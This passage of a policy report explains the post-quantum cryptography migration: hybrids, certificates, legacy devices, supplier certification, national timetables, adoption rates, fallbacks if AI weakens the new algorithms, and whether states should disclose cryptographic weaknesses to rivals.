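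*What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026), from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues that any agency that needed the NSA to tell it to make an inventory this December had ignored earlier orders. That is a little unfair, because the NSA was addressing the operators of national security systems, which Vought's memo exempts. But those operators have had their own post-quantum rules since 2022.

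### Running the old and new methods together

Many organisations, including Signal, use a hybrid during the transition. It combines an elliptic-curve secret with an ML-KEM secret, so an eavesdropper has to break both. If the risks were independent, and elliptic curves had a 30% chance of failing over some period and ML-KEM a 10% chance, the chance of both failing would be 3%. The real chance is probably higher than independence would imply, because an AI that is good at attacking one may be good at attacking the other.

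Government experts disagree about hybrids. Vought calls them an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap" and leaves the choice to each agency. The NSA doesn't require them on national security systems, while the German and French cybersecurity agencies recommend them. Hybrids need more code, which can contain more mistakes, and somebody eventually has to remove the old half.

For web traffic, the case for keeping the elliptic-curve half is strong even if the rumours are true. If ML-KEM failed, an attacker would still have to spend millions of dollars to break each key in the weakened elliptic-curve half, which is enough to prevent mass surveillance. Keeping that half also adds very little data.

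A hybrid, which combines an old encryption method with a new one, doesn't help if an attacker can trick the browser and the bank into using the old method alone. Websites were still accepting weak "export" keys 15 years after the United States dropped the export rules that led to them. Someone therefore has to disable the old options, which may lock out customers with old devices. US federal civilian agencies must support TLS 1.3, which hybrids rely on, by 2 January 2030.

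### Certificates

A post-quantum key exchange hides the customer's password from an eavesdropper, but the browser still checks the bank's identity with older signatures. Replacing those is harder because the new ones are much larger. A typical connection carries about five signatures and two public keys. Together they take up about 450 bytes with elliptic curves, but would take up about 14,700 with the smallest version of ML-DSA. On a slow mobile connection of one megabit a second, the extra data would delay the start of page loading by more than a tenth of a second.

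GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) describes a proposed solution called Merkle Tree Certificates. The authority that issues certificates hashes each one, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left. It signs only that last hash, which browsers can download in advance. A bank can then prove that its certificate is among a million by sending 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The bank's public key and its signature on the conversation bring the total to about 4,400 bytes.

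Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, aims to be ready to issue these certificates by the end of March 2027. It still needs Google's approval before Chrome will accept them.

Google also plans to make Chrome stop trusting certificate authorities' keys on P-256, a very common 256-bit curve, on 15 March 2027, according to *Google Chrome sets March 15 deadline for major cryptographic overhaul* (Stephanie, 2026). Anyone who could calculate one of those keys could impersonate almost any website, so it makes sense to replace them first. Few authorities can ignore the date, because Chrome is the most popular browser. No government has set a deadline that will affect so much of the web so soon.

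### Equipment that nobody can update

Many devices check each software update against a public key that the manufacturer permanently stored in a chip. If the signature method fails, no update can replace that key. A power-station controller bought in 2026 and used for 20 years could accept forged elliptic-curve signatures until 2046. The NSA therefore wants buyers to demand stronger signatures now and to leave enough spare memory and processing power for later methods.

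The owner of an older device can replace it, disconnect it or put it behind a gateway that encrypts its traffic with a post-quantum method. A gateway is much cheaper than a new controller, but it won't stop a fake update that reaches the device some other way, such as on an engineer's laptop. Vought told agencies to prioritize replacing or retiring systems that can't support the new methods.

*Moving to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), a Google Cloud post, also recommends changing keys regularly. If breaking a key costs $10 million, changing it monthly instead of yearly raises an attacker's cost of reading a year of an organisation's traffic from $10 million to $120 million. This is a cheap precaution for servers, but it doesn't help devices with permanent keys.

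### Suppliers

Most organisations buy their encryption inside other products, so they have to wait for their suppliers to replace it. Wiley Connect's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography* explains that in January 2026 the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency listed types of product that already come with post-quantum encryption. When federal agencies buy these types of product, they should now choose only versions that have it.

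Certified replacements may still be in short supply. According to R Street Institute, only 16 implementations of post-quantum methods had the required federal security certification in September. The June executive order told NIST to speed up certification by mid-December, but R Street Institute saw no sign of that happening. Certification is slow partly by design, because testers look for programming mistakes that can make a mathematically sound method insecure.

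Some steps also have to happen in order. An agency can't issue new certificates until it has set up new certificate authorities, and it can't set those up until its suppliers support the new signatures. Extra staff would do little to shorten that wait.

### The timetable

President Trump's executive order of 22 June 2026, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), sets the main American deadlines. Civilian agencies must switch their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. Vought's memo gives them until 2035 for the rest, so Otto (2026) overstates the change in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* by writing that the order moved the deadline for completing the federal transition from 2035 to 2030.

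Britain's dates are similar, according to Silicon Republic's *UK cybersecurity agency releases post-quantum guidelines*. The EU's members agreed in June 2025 on a roadmap under which every country should also have a first national plan by the end of 2026.

| Who | What | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | New purchases must be quantum-resistant | From 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems, the critical ones earlier | First half of 2027 |
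| Cloudflare | Its products and infrastructure | End of 2027 (previously 2029) |
| Google | Its own migration | 2029 |
| US civilian agencies | Most important systems: keys, then signatures | End of 2030, then end of 2031 |
| US civilian agencies | Remaining systems | 2035 |
| Britain | Plans; priority upgrades; everything | 2028; 2031; 2035 |
| European Union | High-risk uses; medium-risk uses | End of 2030; end of 2035 |
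| Australia | End of older public-key methods in government | End of 2030 |

China is choosing its own cryptographic standards. In February 2025 a Chinese government institute invited proposals from around the world for new public-key methods, symmetric ciphers and hash functions. The invitation set no date for replacing the algorithms now in use.

The December warnings have changed companies' plans more than governments'. Cloudflare brought its deadline forward by two years the day after the NSA's announcement (Cloudflare, 2026). Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, confirmed that the company had been "briefed on something" and called it "a big deal", according to TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026). Google had chosen 2029 as its deadline in March (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*),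 and Google Cloud repeated that date in December. Google also aims to reduce the danger from stored traffic, the most urgent part of the work, by 2027 (Mascellino, 2026, *Google Targets 2027 for First Major Post-Quantum Security Milestone*).

Kovacs (2026) notes in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that American, British and Australian agencies all called for organizations to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography. But the British agency, the NCSC, wanted urgent action in line with its existing timetable, and the White House has not announced earlier dates.

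It is worrying that Anthropic and OpenAI are hurrying so much, because they know exactly what the weakness is. But their systems are also newer than a tax office's and easier to change. A government could respond without rewriting its whole timetable by setting a 2027 deadline for its most valuable signing keys and leaving the other deadlines alone.

### How much has moved

Cloudflare reports that 73% of human visitors' connections to its network use post-quantum key exchange, close to the official estimate for British internet traffic. This happened quickly because a few companies control the main browsers and cloud services. Once they updated both, most people got the new protection without doing anything.

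The figure covers only the connection between a visitor's browser and Cloudflare. When a customer visits a shop that uses Cloudflare, the company often makes a second connection to the shop's own server. Cloudflare Radar's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide* measures those servers separately. Cloudflare's *Automatic Key Exchange* (2026) describes how the company tests which methods each server supports and uses a post-quantum one where it can, but Cloudflare can't make an old server support one.

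The 73% also excludes certificates, and it is weak evidence about factories, cash machines or the links between a bank's offices. Those systems have many owners and suppliers, so replacing their encryption will probably be much slower.

### If AI weakens the replacements too

The lattice attack that Anthropic published in November is far too slow to threaten ML-KEM or ML-DSA, but a better one could appear during the migration. Governments can prepare for that in several ways, all of which have drawbacks.

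Cryptographic agility, the ability to swap one method for another quickly, would make the next migration shorter. In Vought's example, a settings file names the method, so an administrator can change it without waiting for a new version of the program. Cutting Mosca's y, the migration time, from seven years to one would protect six more years of messages. But agile systems need spare memory and processing power, and attackers can try to push a program that supports several methods into using the weakest. Agility also doesn't help against a secret break, because defenders don't know they need to switch.

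Combining encryption methods based on unrelated hard problems protects people even when the break is secret. A connection could combine elliptic curves, ML-KEM and HQC (NIST's planned backup), but it would send about 9,000 bytes instead of the 2,300 that today's hybrid needs. Classic McEliece has gone unbroken for much longer than ML-KEM or HQC, but its smallest public key is about 260,000 bytes. Two embassies could easily exchange keys that size once a year, but a web browser could not do so for every page. The protection is also weaker than it looks, because ML-KEM, HQC and McEliece all rely on the difficulty of solving equations that contain errors.

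For signatures, governments already have a good alternative in SLH-DSA, which relies only on hashes. Vought describes it as a robust fallback that is slower and has larger signatures. The size would matter a great deal for web pages but hardly matters for software updates, since a 7,856-byte signature would add less than 0.01% to a 100-megabyte file. Makers of equipment that will last for decades therefore have a strong reason to choose hash-based signatures now.

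The last precaution is to prepare to deliver keys without public-key methods, in case all of those methods fail. Vought's memo advises agencies to avoid protocols based on symmetric keys, but doesn't explain why. The usual objection is that someone has to deliver and guard a great many secrets, which is a reasonable concern for a whole government but a weaker one for a small, critical network. Fifty electricity control centres would need 1,225 keys to give every pair its own, and couriers could deliver them once a year. The centres could mix these keys with ML-KEM, so that stealing a courier's drive wouldn't be enough to read their messages.

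### Jobs that only governments can do

Companies that lose money when their encryption fails have more reason to replace it than a hospital, whose patients bear most of the harm if someone reads their records. Chris Hickman, an executive at the security company Keyfactor, told Otto that the change would be hardest for critical infrastructure and other organisations without the money or staff to move quickly. Keyfactor sells products for replacing encryption, but his point is hard to dispute.

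Funding for these organisations has barely begun. In 2024 the White House estimated that the federal migration would cost about $7.1 billion over ten years, excluding national security systems. Under June's order, agencies must help the owners of critical infrastructure make plans, but the owners get no new money, and even funding for federal systems depends on what Congress approves. The administration is also bringing AI, cloud and chip companies together with energy and healthcare firms. This may spread advice, but it won't pay for a hospital's new equipment.

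Governments have done more through their own purchasing. Besides the list of products and the rule for national security systems, the June order calls for a regulation that would require contractors to comply with NIST's standards by the end of 2030. Officials have until 19 December to publish a proposal. A company that upgrades its product to keep a government contract will often sell the same version to everyone else, so the regulation could also help buyers with no bargaining power.

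Small organisations mostly need automatic updates. A shop that rents its website from a large provider may already have post-quantum key exchange on the site, but an old payment terminal may never get it. A government could require manufacturers to support devices for longer, or pay for upgrades to free software that thousands of small organisations use.

Poorer countries face larger bills relative to their economies. Replacing 50 million identity cards at $3 each would cost $150 million, not counting changes to the machines that read them. The June order directs American diplomats to encourage "key countries" to adopt NIST's standards, but offers those countries no money. Some governments will also remember that NIST once approved Dual_EC_DRBG. Paying independent experts in those countries to test the new methods would win more trust than diplomatic encouragement.

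Governments also have to warn people without causing panic. December's warning was mixed, combining a call for speed with an assurance that there was no widespread danger yet. The R Street Institute worries that organisations will read the NSA's advice to "immediately accelerate" as an order to finish immediately, and cause outages by installing encryption their equipment can't handle.

The British warning was more useful because it contained different advice for different organisations. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, told those with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up, and advised a "measured approach" for most others. A good warning would also give ordinary people something simple to do, such as installing updates and replacing phones that no longer receive them.

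### Telling a rival about a weakness

Suppose the United States finds a weakness in encryption that both it and China use. Reading Chinese data would be worth 6 units to the United States, but China reading American data would do it 10 units of harm. If p is the chance that China has found the same weakness, keeping the secret is worth 6 − 10p on average. If everyone replaces the method, both the gain and the harm fall to zero. The United States should therefore prefer replacement if p is above 60%. If the harm were 20 units instead of 10 because the United States depends more on computers, the threshold would fall to 30%.

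On these assumptions, a country that thinks its rival probably has the same weakness should push to replace the weakened encryption without waiting for a promise in return. Giving up missiles is different, because a country that disarms alone is left exposed. AI raises p, the probability that the rival has the same weakness, because several laboratories may find it within months.

An agreement between two rival governments would be most useful when each wrongly thinks that only it can break most encryption. Both could promise to warn the public within a fixed time of finding a practical attack on a common encryption method, and to delay publishing the details while people switch to a safer one. They could also set up a direct line for emergencies. Telling the rival privately how the attack works would be a bad idea, since the rival could use it against anyone who hadn't yet switched.

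Rival states could not check what weaknesses the others were keeping secret, and existing promises have been weak. In 2015 the UN General Assembly endorsed voluntary norms that encourage states to report flaws in information technology responsibly, but the NSA went on using EternalBlue, which exploited an unreported flaw in Microsoft Windows, for more than a year afterwards. No publicly known agreement between rival states requires them to disclose weaknesses in cryptography.

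China's separate standards could make such an agreement harder to reach. If Chinese systems stop using the same methods as American ones, each government will have less to lose by keeping quiet about a weakness in the other's. However, separate standards would also make a single discovery less likely to break encryption in both countries. The two governments could keep some of their shared interest in disclosing weaknesses by letting each other's cryptographers test both sets of methods and publish what they find.
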